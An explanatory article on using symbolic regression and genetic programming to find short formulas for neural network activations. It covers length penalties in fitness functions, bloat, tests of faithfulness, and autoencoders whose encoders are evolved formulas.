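# Explaining neural network activations with short evolved formulas: symbolic regression that rewards accuracy and penalises length

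## Background: activations, evolved formulas and what makes an explanation faithful

Symbolic regression searches for a mathematical formula that fits a set of data, finding both the form of the formula and the numbers in it. Ordinary regression adjusts only the numbers in a form chosen beforehand, such as a straight line. Most symbolic regression programs use genetic programming, in which a computer keeps a population of candidate formulas, scores them and breeds new ones from those with better scores.

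Scientists mostly apply symbolic regression to measurements. Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, compares it to the work of Johannes Kepler, who found from thirty years of planetary observations that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its orbital radius. The data can also come from inside a neural network, in which case the formula describes what the network, or one part of it, computes. This procedure is called symbolic distillation.

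### Layers, activations and autoencoders

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a vector (a list of numbers) and puts out another. Layers are made of units. A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One common choice, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if a ReLU unit has weights 2 and −1 and constant 0.5, the inputs 3 and 1 give a sum of 5.5, so it outputs 5.5. The inputs 0 and 1 give a sum of −0.5, so it outputs 0. A unit's output for a given input is called its activation. The activations of all the units in a layer form the vector that the next layer takes as its input.

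Training sets a network's weights automatically, through a long series of small adjustments that reduce the network's error. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers know every weight exactly and can rerun any calculation as often as they like, yet they usually can't tell how the network does its task.

An autoencoder is a network whose training target is its own input. Its first half, the encoder, turns the input into a short vector called the latent code. Its second half, the decoder, turns the latent code back into something as close to the input as it can get. If the input has a hundred numbers and the latent code has three, plain copying is impossible, and training pushes the encoder towards whichever three numbers let the decoder rebuild the most. The input reconstruction error measures how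 far the rebuilt version is from the original. In symbols, for an input h,

z = φ(W₁h + b₁) and W₂z + b₂ ≈ h,

where z is the latent code, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are vectors of constants, and φ is the nonlinear function. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give this one-layer form for the sparse autoencoder, a variant that researchers use on language models. There the code is much longer than the input, but only a few of its entries are active at a time. In the ordinary, compressing kind the latent code is an inviting target for symbolic regression, since it offers only a handful of activations to explain.

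### How genetic programming finds a formula

Genetic programming stores each formula as an expression tree, in which operators and functions are the inner nodes and variables and constants are the leaves. In the tree for sin(x) + 2x, the plus sign is at the top and has two branches. The left branch is sin, with x below it, and the right branch is a multiplication sign, with 2 and x below it. The usual measure of a formula's complexity is its number of nodes, which is six here because each x counts separately.

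The complexity score is a convention that users can change. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026) count a sine or an exponential as three points instead of one in *SymTorch*, a software package for symbolic distillation. This would raise the complexity of sin(x) + 2x to eight.

A single mutation, changing the plus sign at the top of the tree to a minus sign, turns the formula into sin(x) − 2x. It still has six nodes, but its value at x = 1 drops from about 2.84 to about −1.16. One edit can make a good formula much less accurate or a bad one much more accurate, so the search needs many edits and a way to sort them.

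Programs differ in how they run the search. The settings below are the defaults Cranmer gives for PySR, the open-source program that SymTorch uses for fitting.

The user first chooses which operators may appear in the formulas. The default set in gplearn, another free program, contains only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. A search limited to those four could approximate sin(x) + 2x over some range but could not express it exactly. Once the operators are chosen, PySR fills 40 separate populations with 1,000 random formulas each. Each formula has only three nodes, such as 3.2 + x, and nearly all of them are useless.

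Each formula gets a score, called its fitness, which depends on its length and on how far its outputs are from the target values (often measured as the mean squared difference). To select a formula, the program holds a tournament. It draws 12 formulas at random from a population and picks the fittest with probability 0.9. If it passes over that one, it picks the next fittest with probability 0.9, and so on, so the second fittest is picked about 9% of the time. The program deliberately doesn't always pick the fittest, because a mediocre formula sometimes contains a useful part. According to gplearn's *Introduction to GP*, large tournaments reach a solution sooner, while small ones keep more variety in the population and may reach a better solution.

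The program copies the winner and usually mutates the copy. PySR has eight kinds of mutation, including changing a constant, swapping one operator for another, inserting a node, reducing a branch to a single leaf, and replacing the whole formula with a random one. It may reject a mutation that worsens the score, and is more likely to do so towards the end of each round. An accepted copy replaces the oldest formula in the population rather than the worst, which keeps the population from converging too early on similar formulas.

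About one time in a hundred, PySR instead performs a crossover, running two tournaments and swapping branches between the two winners. For example, swapping the 2x in sin(x) + 2x with the x·x in x·x + 3 gives sin(x) + x·x and 2x + 3.

Mutation is a poor way to find exact constants. If the true relation is sin(x) + 2.37x, the search may find the right tree early and then take a long time to change a 2 into 2.37. So after each round of evolution, PySR holds every tree fixed and tunes its constants with BFGS, a standard numerical optimisation method that uses the slope of the error to reduce it. Cranmer reports that this step significantly improves the discovery of equations with real-valued constants. PySR also simplifies the algebra at this point, but not more often, because the search must pass through redundant formulas to reach some useful ones. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero, but one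 more mutation can turn it into x·x − x·y.

Then the cycle starts again, with a few formulas migrating between populations. At the end, the search returns a list of the most accurate formula found at each complexity. The formulas that no other formula on the list beats on both error and complexity make up the Pareto front, and the user or a rule picks one of these. The search is not guaranteed to find the best possible formula. Symbolic regression is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and Cranmer notes that this holds even for data with few variables.

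### Why anyone wants a formula for an activation

The weights already give an exact formula for every activation, but it is too long to explain anything. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 units has 10,100 weights and constants. Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, hope to find an expression that is short as well as explicit, so that a person can see which inputs matter and how they combine. For example, a reader can see that sin(x) + 2x rises steadily with a ripple on top.

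A formula also makes more specific predictions than a description in words. Researchers often describe a unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research into the mechanisms inside networks, reports that annotators using this method have assigned very different meanings to the same direction in a language model's activations, depending on which dataset supplied the examples. A formula gives a definite number for any input, including untried ones, and anyone can check that number by running the network on the same input.

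A short formula isn't necessarily an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat explanation as a form of compression, but they add that a zip file is also compressed and doesn't help anyone understand its contents. A formula's operators have to mean something to the reader, so five nested sines wouldn't explain an activation however well they fit it.

### Three tests of faithfulness

A formula can be readable and still be wrong about the network. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation agrees with what the network computes, and not only with the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which is agreement in the final outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate values to match the network's activations layer by layer. For example, squaring x and subtracting 1 gives the same output for every x as multiplying x − 1 by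 x + 1, but a description of the steps in one procedure would be false of the other.

The weakest test of a formula is whether it matches the data used to fit it. The activation-matching error measures this as the distance between the formula's output and the network's recorded activation on the same input. A large error is enough to reject the formula, but a small one is only weak evidence for it, because the search fitted the formula to these same activations and infinitely many formulas pass through any finite set of points.

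Matching a unit on new or shifted inputs is a stricter requirement than matching it on the recorded ones. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x + 1), and every recorded input lies between 0 and 5. The formula 2x + 1 has zero error on that range, but at x = −3 the unit outputs 0 and the formula gives −5. Holding back part of the data as a check wouldn't expose this error, because the held-back inputs would come from the same range. The search couldn't discover the cut-off, because it doesn't affect any of the recorded outputs. The preference for short formulas makes the problem worse, because 2x + 1 has five nodes and the true formula has seven, and the two are equally accurate on the recorded data.

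Something similar happens in trained networks. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) to match brackets, then simplified the vectors that determine the model's attention. With these vectors reduced to four dimensions, in a model with a hidden dimension of 32, the simplified model still made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model's predictions matched it less closely. When they instead replaced the model's graded attention with an all-or-nothing version, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. This is also a failure of faithfulness, because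 anyone relying on the simplified model would have overestimated the original.

How far to shift the inputs is a matter of judgement. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, calls for controlled shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism and break the shortcuts that could imitate it. Ladner and Althoff go further and don't rely on sampling. They call a stand-in faithful if its output stays within a small margin δ of the original's for *every* input in a region, and they use formal verification to prove such bounds. For the unit above, δ would have to be at least 5 in any region that includes x = −3.

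The replacement test puts the formula into the network in place of the part it explains and measures how well the whole network then performs. This weighs errors by their consequences. If the next layer multiplies an activation by 50, an error of 0.1 becomes an error of 5, but if the next layer all but ignores the activation, even a very inaccurate formula does little harm. Because a good result may only mean that the network barely uses the part, the test needs a control run with the part removed altogether. Tan and colleagues include this control when they replace layers of a language model. Like any test on familiar inputs, a replacement test on such inputs can miss errors that appear only on other inputs, so a more demanding version uses shifted data. For example, if 2x + 1 replaced max(0, 2x + 1), the network would perform exactly as before until x fell below −0.5.

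Explanations that are each faithful to one component may not be faithful when combined, because small errors can compound. For this reason, *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) sets separate requirements for matching a single component, for replacing it, and for doing either with a sequence of components starting at the input. If ten replaced components each preserved the right answer 99% of the time and failed independently, the chain would preserve it only about 90% of the time.

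### Short and faithful at once

Physicists are used to giving up some accuracy for a shorter formula. Tan and colleagues give the example of Newton's F = ma, which is more useful because it deliberately leaves out drag and relativity. Such omissions are harder to accept when explaining a neural network, because the omitted term may determine what the network does on an unusual input. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, therefore set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that reaches it. The question for evolved formulas is whether any short formula meets that minimum, and whether the answer changes with the size of the network.

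There is reason to expect that it does, because the number of possible formulas grows combinatorially with the number of input variables. Tan and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to distilling larger components. A unit in a toy network may depend on two or three variables. GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, passes vectors of 768 numbers from layer to layer. SymTorch fits a separate formula to each output, so describing one such layer directly would take 768 formulas, each with up to 768 variables to choose from.

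## The fitness function: what is reconstructed and how length is penalised

The fitness function decides which of these many formulas survive, so its design largely determines what kind of explanation the search produces. The usual form adds a penalty for length to a measure of error:

fitness = error + λ × complexity.

A lower fitness value is better here. The penalty for each node is λ (lambda). If λ is 0.01, an extra node is worth adding only when it reduces the error by more than 0.01. The user can choose what the formula should be accurate about and how to count its length.

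### Three errors that "reconstruction" can mean

For an encoder E and a decoder D, the input reconstruction error is the average of ‖x − D(E(x))‖² over the data. This score suits an autoencoder whose encoder is itself an evolved formula, because the search then has no existing network to match.

For a formula f and a trained network's activation a, the activation-matching error is the average of (f(x) − a(x))².

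The replacement test measures the loss after replacement. For a language model, this would usually be perplexity, which indicates how badly the model predicts text.

A low input reconstruction error does not imply a low activation-matching error. Suppose every data point has the form (t, 2t), so one number is enough to describe it. A network's encoder might compute the code tanh(3t), where tanh is an S-shaped function that maps every number to between −1 and 1, while an evolved encoder might compute t. Both codes allow zero input reconstruction error. From the evolved code z = t, a decoder returns (z, 2z). From the network's code z = tanh(3t), a decoder computes t = artanh(z)/3 and returns (t, 2t). But at t = 0.5 the network's activation is about 0.91 and the evolved code is 0.5, so the formula t does not describe what the network computes.

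A replacement test would reveal the mismatch if the network's decoder is unchanged. When it receives 0.5 instead of 0.91, the decoder computes artanh(0.5)/3 ≈ 0.18 and reconstructs the point (0.5, 1) as roughly (0.18, 0.37). For t = 1 and above, its output is undefined because artanh isn't defined there.

Training a new decoder for the code t would bring the error back to zero, but the result would no longer test the original network. Tan and colleagues' SymTorch offers this kind of retraining, in which the rest of the network keeps training around a fixed formula to compensate for the formula's errors. The loss is evidence of faithfulness if it is measured before this retraining, since afterwards it mostly shows how well the other layers can adapt.

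The search and the final test can use different measures of error. Tan and colleagues fit their formulas to recorded activations, then put the chosen formula into the network and measure the loss. Using recorded activations saves compute because the network runs only once on each input. Scoring every candidate by the loss after replacement would require rerunning the network for each of many thousands of formulas. The drawback is that the search treats errors of the same size alike, regardless of how much they would affect the network's output.

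### Setting the price of a node

Suppose a search has returned four formulas, with the complexities and errors shown here.

| Nodes | Error | Has the lowest total when λ is | PySR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | above 0.25 | none |
| 3 | 0.5 | between 0.245 and 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.01 | between 0.0005 and 0.245 | 1.96 |
| 9 | 0.008 | below 0.0005 | 0.06 |

The totals for the two longest formulas are 0.01 + 5λ and 0.008 + 9λ. The four extra nodes reduce the error by 0.002, or 0.0005 each, so the nine-node formula has a lower total than the five-node one only if λ is below 0.0005. Going from three nodes to five reduces the error by 0.49, or 0.245 per node. The five-node formula therefore has the lowest total for any λ between 0.0005 and 0.245, a range that spans a factor of nearly 500.

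The selection of the three-node formula is much more sensitive to small changes in its error. If its error were 0.52 instead of 0.5, it would not have the best fitness at any value of λ, even though no other formula would beat it on both error and length. A weighted sum can therefore miss parts of the Pareto front.

The right λ also depends on the scale of the activation. If every activation were ten times larger, the squared errors would be a hundred times larger and the node counts would stay the same. The nine-node formula would then have the lowest total for any λ below 0.05. So a penalty that suits one unit of a network may be far too weak or too strong for another. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* by dividing the error by the variance of the target and multiplying by 100, so a formula that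 always predicts the average scores 100 on any dataset.

### How PySR chooses from its list

PySR largely avoids the choice of λ. According to PySR's *API Reference*, the multiplier for complexity is zero by default. The program instead counts how many formulas it has at each size and uses the counts in its tournaments, so the search covers all sizes up to a default limit of 30. It uses length again when it recommends one formula from its final list.

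For this it gives each formula on the list a score that compares it with the next shorter one:

score = −ln(error / previous error) / (complexity − previous complexity).

Going from one node to three halves the error, which gives a score of −ln(0.5)/2 = 0.35. Going from three nodes to five reduces the error to a fiftieth, which gives −ln(0.02)/2 = 1.96. The last four nodes cut the error by only a fifth, which gives −ln(0.8)/4 = 0.06. Because the score uses ratios of errors, the units of the activation cancel out.

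According to its documentation, PySR's default setting, "best", picks the highest-scoring formula among those whose error is at most 1.5 times that of the most accurate one. Tan and colleagues leave out this error limit when they describe PySR's choice. In the example the limit is 0.012, which admits the formulas with five and nine nodes, and PySR picks the one with five.

If the nine-node formula had an error of 0.006, the cut-off would fall to 0.009 and exclude the five-node formula, so PySR would return the nine-node formula instead, with a score of about 0.13. The "score" setting has no cut-off and would still return the five-node formula, while "accuracy" ignores length. None of these settings guarantees a good match. The cut-off is relative to the best formula found, and PySR recommends a formula even if every one on the list describes the activation badly.

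### Bloat

Long formulas can fill the population during the search even if a short one is picked at the end. This problem is called bloat, and the 2018 paper *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* quotes a standard definition of it as "program growth without (significant) return in terms of fitness". For example, x, x + 0 and x + (y − y) compute the same thing with one, three and five nodes.

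Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, review several explanations for why evolved formulas grow longer. One is that once a search stops finding better formulas, selection mostly keeps new versions of the best one so far, and any function has many more long versions than short ones. Another is that inactive material protects a formula from damage. Most mutations and crossovers damage a formula, but a change inside a branch that the formula multiplies by zero has no effect. This makes formulas with a lot of such material more likely to have undamaged offspring, but also harder to improve.

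To measure the redundancy, Banzhaf and Bakurov evolved formulas for five real-world datasets with no limit on depth. They compared the outputs of all the branches of each tree on the training data and replaced large branches with the smallest branch that gave the same outputs. The average tree shrank by a factor of two to three, so at least half of it was redundant. When they also merged branches with similar outputs, trees shrank by a factor of 10 to 20, and one example was reduced to a single node, but the best formulas became less accurate.

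The exact version of this procedure is guaranteed to preserve a formula's outputs only on the training data. If every recorded x is above −0.5, it would shorten the earlier example max(0, 2x + 1) to 2x + 1, removing the unit's zero output below −0.5 along with any redundant nodes.

### Ways to keep formulas short

Any positive λ discourages bloat, because redundant nodes increase the penalty without reducing the error. A milder rule selects the shorter formula only when two formulas have equal error. It would shorten x + 0 to x, but in the example above it would keep all nine nodes to reduce the error from 0.01 to 0.008.

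Another approach treats length as a second objective. The search keeps a whole Pareto front, which shows how much accuracy each extra node adds. This needs no λ and can find formulas that a weighted sum would miss. However, it uses part of the population on formulas too crude to be useful, and the user still has to choose a formula from the front.

Hard limits are simpler than length penalties, but they can be very loose. In *Can Genetic Programming Do Manifold Learning Too?*, Lensen, Xue and Zhang (2019) evolved formulas that compress data. Their fitness function had no length term, and the only limit on size was a maximum tree depth of eight. A tree with eight levels below its root can hold 511 nodes if every operator takes two inputs, and more if it uses their five-input operator. A depth limit therefore restricts nesting much more than length. SRNet, the method of Luo and colleagues for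 fitting a formula to each layer of a small network, also has no length term in its fitness function.

A user can also restrict particular operators. PySR's *Features and Options* gives an example that limits the exponent of a power to a single constant or variable, which permits (x + 3)^5.5 and forbids 5.5^(x + 3). Another setting bans chosen combinations, such as a cosine inside a sine. Raising an operator's complexity from one to three is less strict, because the search can still use the operator where it reduces the error enough. For all these measures, the user must know beforehand which operators will be hard to read, and a ban does harm if the network computes the forbidden combination.

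### What counts as long

Node count is PySR's default measure of complexity, but *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) also uses several others. The formulas 2x + 1 and sin(sin(sin(sin(x)))) both have five nodes, but the first has two operators and a depth of two, while the second has four operators and a depth of four. Adding up the sizes of all the subtrees, which penalises nesting, gives 11 for the first and 15 for the second. If each sine counts as three nodes, as in SymTorch, the totals are 5 and 13.

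Some researchers combine several counts. *Agentic Discovery of Simple Symbolic Inventory Policies* (2026) adds the number of nodes, the depth, twice the number of fitted constants and 1.5 times the number of nonlinear operators. On that scale, a single fitted constant scores 4. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) finds no consensus on which measure to use, so complexities from different papers are often not comparable.

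A formula's length also depends on which operators are available, even when the measure of length stays the same. In an extreme case, *All elementary functions from a single operator* (Odrzywołek, 2026) builds every function on a scientific calculator from the constant 1 and one operator, eml(x, y) = exp(x) − ln(y). Written this way, exp(x) is eml(x, 1), which has three nodes, and ln(x) is eml(1, eml(eml(1, x), 1)), which has seven. With an ordinary set of operators, each has two. The number π, elsewhere a single constant, has a length of 193 in a table of known expressions that *Evaluating the Exp-Minus-Log Sheffer Operator for Battery Characterization* (2026) draws on.

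The ReLU is the important case for neural networks. With a maximum operator, max(0, 2x + 1) has seven nodes. With an absolute value instead, the shortest obvious equivalent is (s + |s|)/2, where s is 2x + 1. This formula has 14 nodes because s appears twice. SymTorch's default operators are addition, multiplication, 1/x, sine and exponential. No finite combination of these has a ReLU's sharp corner, so a search with the default settings can only approximate a ReLU unit, and a closer approximation will generally need more nodes. A long formula may therefore result from badly chosen operators rather than from a complicated computation in the network.

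### GP-EMaL: a detailed penalty and its cost

Cravens, Lensen and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic Programming for Explainable Manifold Learning*, built a penalty that combines a formula's size, shape and choice of operators. Their method, GP-EMaL, compresses data directly rather than explaining a network. Each evolved formula produces one number of the compressed version.

Its error measures whether data points keep the same neighbours. For each point, the program ranks all the others by distance, once in the original data and once in the compressed version, and computes the correlation between the two rankings. The error is the average of (1 − correlation)/2 over all points, which is 0 if the rankings agree and 1 if they are reversed. This is closer to input reconstruction than to activation matching, since it depends only on what the compressed version preserves of the data.

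In the earlier example, the evolved code t would have zero error, but the network's own code tanh(3t) would not. The point at t = 0.5 is nearer to 0.3 than to 0.8, but tanh(3t) compresses the upper end of the range so much that 0.8 becomes the nearer one. A perfect copy of the network's code would therefore score worse by this standard than the formula t, which misdescribes that code.

The complexity of a tree T is

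F(T) = S × Σ (operator cost + A),

where the sum runs over the operators in the tree. Each operator's cost depends on the complexities L and R of its two branches. Addition and subtraction cost L + R. Multiplication and division cost L × R, or the larger of L and R if that is more. All other operators, including the ReLU and the maximum, cost 2^(L + R). So joining two branches of complexity 5 costs 10 with a plus sign, 25 with a multiplication sign and 1,024 with a maximum. Users can move an operator to another price class. A physicist, for example, might make sines cheap.

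The term A penalises lopsided trees. It equals 2^d − 1, where d is the difference in size between the two branches, so it is zero when the branches are the same size and 7 when one has three more nodes than the other. The factor S is 1 for trees up to three quarters of the maximum size. Above that threshold, S is twice the tree's size as a fraction of the maximum, so the penalty jumps by half when a tree crosses it.

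GP-EMaL treats this complexity as a second objective. Its search algorithm splits the problem into many single-objective ones, each aimed at a different part of the Pareto front. GP-EMaL also limits trees to a depth of 14, but a tree that deep could have more than 30,000 nodes, so the penalty is almost entirely responsible for keeping trees small. The exponential penalties tend to push nonlinear operators to the bottom of the tree, where they act on single variables. In a typical result for COIL20, a set of images of 20 objects, every sigmoid and ReLU was at the bottom.

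To measure how much the shorter formulas reduced accuracy, Cravens and colleagues trained a classifier on the compressed data and compared its accuracy with that of one given all the original features. They made the same comparison for GP-MaL-MO, an earlier method that penalised only the number of formulas, not their length.

On the three easiest of seven datasets, GP-EMaL matched the full-feature classifier with very simple formulas. On MFEAT, which has 649 features, it came close to the full-feature accuracy of about 97% with as few as 40 nodes, while GP-MaL-MO reached about 93% with 100. On two classes of MNIST digits, it was at most one percentage point below full-feature accuracy with about 100 nodes, while GP-MaL-MO used 500. On COIL20, GP-EMaL's typical result was 94.2% accurate with a largest tree of seven nodes, and the comparable GP-MaL-MO result was 99.1% accurate with a largest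 tree of 31.

The worst case was Isolet, which has 617 features and 26 classes. GP-EMaL stayed about ten points below the full-feature classifier there, even at its highest complexities. GP-MaL-MO closed the gap, but its formulas needed about 1,000 nodes and 300 different features, which made them too large to read easily. Cravens and colleagues report that the loss on the harder datasets is usually under 5%. They didn't test whether people understood the shorter formulas better, and they list this as future work.

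### Short is not the same as understandable

Virgolin and colleagues did put formulas in front of people. Their online survey drew on 1,000 randomly generated formulas. Some questions asked respondents to estimate a formula's output or pick out its graph. Others asked about its behaviour, for instance whether it stayed bounded as one variable changed. The 334 respondents answered eight questions each and rated their confidence. Virgolin and colleagues multiplied the share of correct answers by the confidence, and fitted a simple model to the result, as a percentage:

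understanding = 79.1 − 0.2 × nodes − 0.5 × operators − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operators − 4.5 × direct nestings of non-arithmetic operators.

An extra node by itself lowers the score by a fifth of a point, and a sine directly inside another sine lowers it by more than twenty times as much. Of the two five-node formulas above, 2x + 1 scores about 77 and the four nested sines score about 49. The model is rough, accounting for only about half of the variation in the survey data, which was combined into 73 data points.

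The model was still useful as a fitness term for penalising formulas that confuse readers. Virgolin and colleagues ran searches on 13 datasets with either this model or plain node count as the second objective. At comparable points on the Pareto front, the formulas found with the model were at least as accurate as those found with node count.

In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), a study of formulas for financial decisions, 36 people found simplified versions easier, but the version they would want to use varied by profession.

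Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, argue that researchers in symbolic regression tend to confuse having few terms with being interpretable. In their view, a formula is interpretable if it helps a scientist understand the mechanism, and extra terms can sometimes help with that. They cite work that calls equations interpretable without explaining what the variables, which are entries of an autoencoder's latent code, mean. The same problem arises for any formula whose inputs are the activations of an earlier layer. For example, z₁ + 2z₂ is easy to calculate but explains little if nobody knows what z₁ and z₂ represent.

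In *Evolving Explanations*, Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026) tested how much explanation an evolved formula needs. They fitted formulas to five datasets with PySR and had a language model describe each one in words. A second copy of the model, which saw only the description, tried to reconstruct the formula. The description passed if the original and reconstructed formulas agreed closely on 200 inputs. If it failed, the first copy wrote a more detailed description, up to five levels of detail.

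Of 250 runs, 84% passed at some level. Longer formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation between node count and the level required was only 0.28, so length accounted for about 8% of the variation. Part of the rest came from the language models, whose results varied between attempts at the same formula. The experiment is only indirect evidence about people because its readers were also language models.

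One of the five datasets, Friedman #2, shows how a short formula can mislead. It is a standard synthetic benchmark whose data come from the formula √(x₀² + (x₁x₂ − 1/(x₁x₃))²). PySR consistently returned x₁·x₂, which has three nodes and accounts for 99.7% of the variance, and every description of it passed. But the formula leaves out x₀ and x₃, and Mayrhuber and colleagues note that it discards structure an expert would find meaningful.

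The same could happen with a network that had learned the full relation. The formula x₁·x₂ would match its output closely on ordinary inputs, and a reader would conclude that the network ignores x₀. But when x₂ is zero, the formula would give zero whatever x₀ is, while the network's output would be at least as large as x₀.

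## Autoencoders whose encoder is an evolved formula

Researchers have put evolved formulas into autoencoders in three ways. Some evolve the encoder and decoder together, some train a neural autoencoder first and then evolve formulas to match its latent code, and others evolve only the encoder and keep a neural decoder. Only the second approach can explain a trained network, because in the other two the encoder is a formula from the start and has no neural counterpart, so it can only describe the data.

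### Evolving both halves

Rodriguez-Coayahuitl, Morales-Reyes and Escalante (2018), in *Towards Deep Representation Learning with Genetic Programming*, evolved complete autoencoders for greyscale images. Each member of their population consists of two groups of expression trees. Each encoder tree computes one number of the latent code from pixel values, and each decoder tree computes one pixel of the reconstruction using only numbers from the code. The fitness is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, with no term for length. The only limit on tree size is a maximum depth of four, which allows up to 31 nodes per tree.

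In the most obvious setup, every encoder tree can use any pixel. Rodriguez-Coayahuitl and colleagues estimate the size of this search for images of 64 × 64 pixels and a code of 32 numbers. A tree that uses each of the 4,096 pixels once needs about 4,096 operators. With four operators to choose from at each position, there are about 4^4096 possible trees for each number in the code. That figure has more than 2,400 digits and doesn't include the choice of constants.

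They therefore cut each image into strips of four neighbouring pixels and evolved a separate small autoencoder for each strip. Three encoder trees compress the four pixels into three numbers, and four decoder trees turn those numbers back into four pixels. By the same estimate, an encoder tree now has only 4⁴ = 256 possible forms. The autoencoders can evolve separately because the mean squared error of a whole image is the average of its strips' errors. But no formula can use a relation between pixels in different strips.

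On the MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels each, this gives 196 strips and 1,372 formulas. Without the strips, the search found nothing useful. Its best autoencoder had an error of about 0.38, whereas returning 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of at most 0.25, because pixel values run from 0 to 1. With the strips, the error fell to 0.027. Scoring each generation on a different batch of 100 images, instead of the whole training set, reduced the error further to 0.015 and cut the running time from at least 40 hours to under two.

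Even 0.015 is less impressive than it looks, because turning four pixels into three numbers is easy. An encoder can copy three pixels and drop the fourth. If the decoder then filled the gap with 0.5, the error would be at most 0.0625, and using a neighbouring pixel's value would usually do better.

The search was also simple. Crossover swapped whole trees between two autoencoders, and mutation replaced a whole tree with a new random one. Every formula in the final autoencoder was therefore randomly generated and never modified, and evolution only selected which formulas to keep together. This can work for trees with four variables, where a random formula has a fair chance of being useful.

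Rodriguez-Coayahuitl and colleagues compared their evolved autoencoder with a neural autoencoder that had one hidden layer and the same compression. After five passes through the MNIST training images, the evolved autoencoder had an error of 0.0088 on new images, compared with 0.0215 for the neural one. But those five passes took 18 hours for the evolved autoencoder and about a minute for the neural one. After 50 passes, which took 11 minutes, the neural autoencoder's error had fallen to 0.0038.

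The evolved autoencoder did better on Olivetti, a set of face photographs with only 360 training images. Its error was 0.0095 after five passes, while the network's was 0.0186 after 50. The network had about 25 million weights to fit to those 360 images. It also had to learn from the data that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, which the strips build into the evolved autoencoder. A fairer comparison would have used a small neural autoencoder for each strip.

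### Stronger compression

*Deep Representation Learning with Genetic Programming*, a doctoral thesis (Rodríguez Coayahuitl, 2020), tested evolved autoencoders on harder tasks. They now compressed blocks of 8 or 16 pixels to a half, a quarter or an eighth of their size, using trees up to six levels deep. The thesis compared them with a fully connected network with three layers in each half, and with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image and so also exploits the similarity between neighbouring pixels. LFWcrop is a larger set of faces, with 12,000 training images. The errors on new images were as follows.

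| Dataset | Compression | Fully connected | Convolutional | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2:1 | 0.0018 | 0.0047 | 0.0158 |
| MNIST | 4:1 | 0.0016 | 0.0079 | 0.0241 |
| MNIST | 8:1 | 0.0020 | 0.0113 | 0.0373 |
| Olivetti | 2:1 | 0.2176 | 0.0085 | 0.0032 |
| Olivetti | 4:1 | 0.0089 | 0.0089 | 0.0058 |
| Olivetti | 8:1 | 0.0063 | 0.0108 | 0.0177 |
| LFWcrop | 2:1 | 0.0349 | 0.0018 | 0.0014 |
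| LFWcrop | 4:1 | 0.0068 | 0.0029 | 0.0024 |
| LFWcrop | 8:1 | 0.0073 | 0.0034 | 0.0050 |

On MNIST, the stronger compression barely changes the fully connected network's error, while the evolved autoencoder's error more than doubles, to almost 19 times the network's. On the faces, the evolved autoencoder has the lowest error of the three at 2:1 and 4:1, but not at 8:1. The 0.2176 in the Olivetti rows is little evidence about formulas, because it comes from a network with about 50 million weights that failed to learn anything from 360 images.

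The evolved autoencoders get worse at higher compression because they need larger blocks. At 8:1 compression, a block needs at least eight pixels for every number in its code, and each additional pixel makes the trees harder to find. Rodríguez Coayahuitl treats 8:1 as the method's upper limit and considers its performance, at best, equal to that of neural networks from fifteen years earlier.

The formulas would also be hard to learn from. At 8:1, a face has 4,608 of them, because each of its 256 blocks has two encoder trees and sixteen decoder trees. Each formula might be short enough to read, but a reader would have to work out what they do together. None of them describes a neural network, since the fitness function compares reconstructed pixels with the original ones.

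### Why autoencoding is hard to evolve

Autoencoding is difficult for genetic programming even on small datasets that neural networks handle easily, partly because the search is large and partly because the code must have the same meaning in the encoder and the decoder. *Image Feature Learning with a Genetic Programming Autoencoder* (Ruberto, Terragni and Moore, 2020) describes the second problem as aligning the two components.

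Suppose again that every data point has the form (t, 2t). One autoencoder in the population copies the first number into its code, so z = t, and decodes it as (z, 2z). Another copies the second number, so z = 2t, and decodes it as (z/2, z). Both reconstruct every point perfectly. If crossover swaps their encoders, both offspring reconstruct the points badly. The first decoder turns the point (1, 2) into (2, 4), and the second turns it into (0.5, 1). A neural autoencoder rarely has this problem, because each small training step adjusts the encoder and the decoder together.

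One remedy is to change less at a time. *Evolving autoencoding structures through genetic programming* (Rodriguez-Coayahuitl, Morales-Reyes and Escalante, 2019) compared different ways of running the search, and the thesis gives the results for 96 combinations of settings on the Olivetti faces, again with four pixels compressed to three numbers. Errors were lower when crossover exchanged a single encoder tree and a single decoder tree between two autoencoders than when it exchanged a whole run of trees from each half. Errors were also lower when the existing autoencoders competed with their offspring for a place in the next generation than when the offspring replaced them all.

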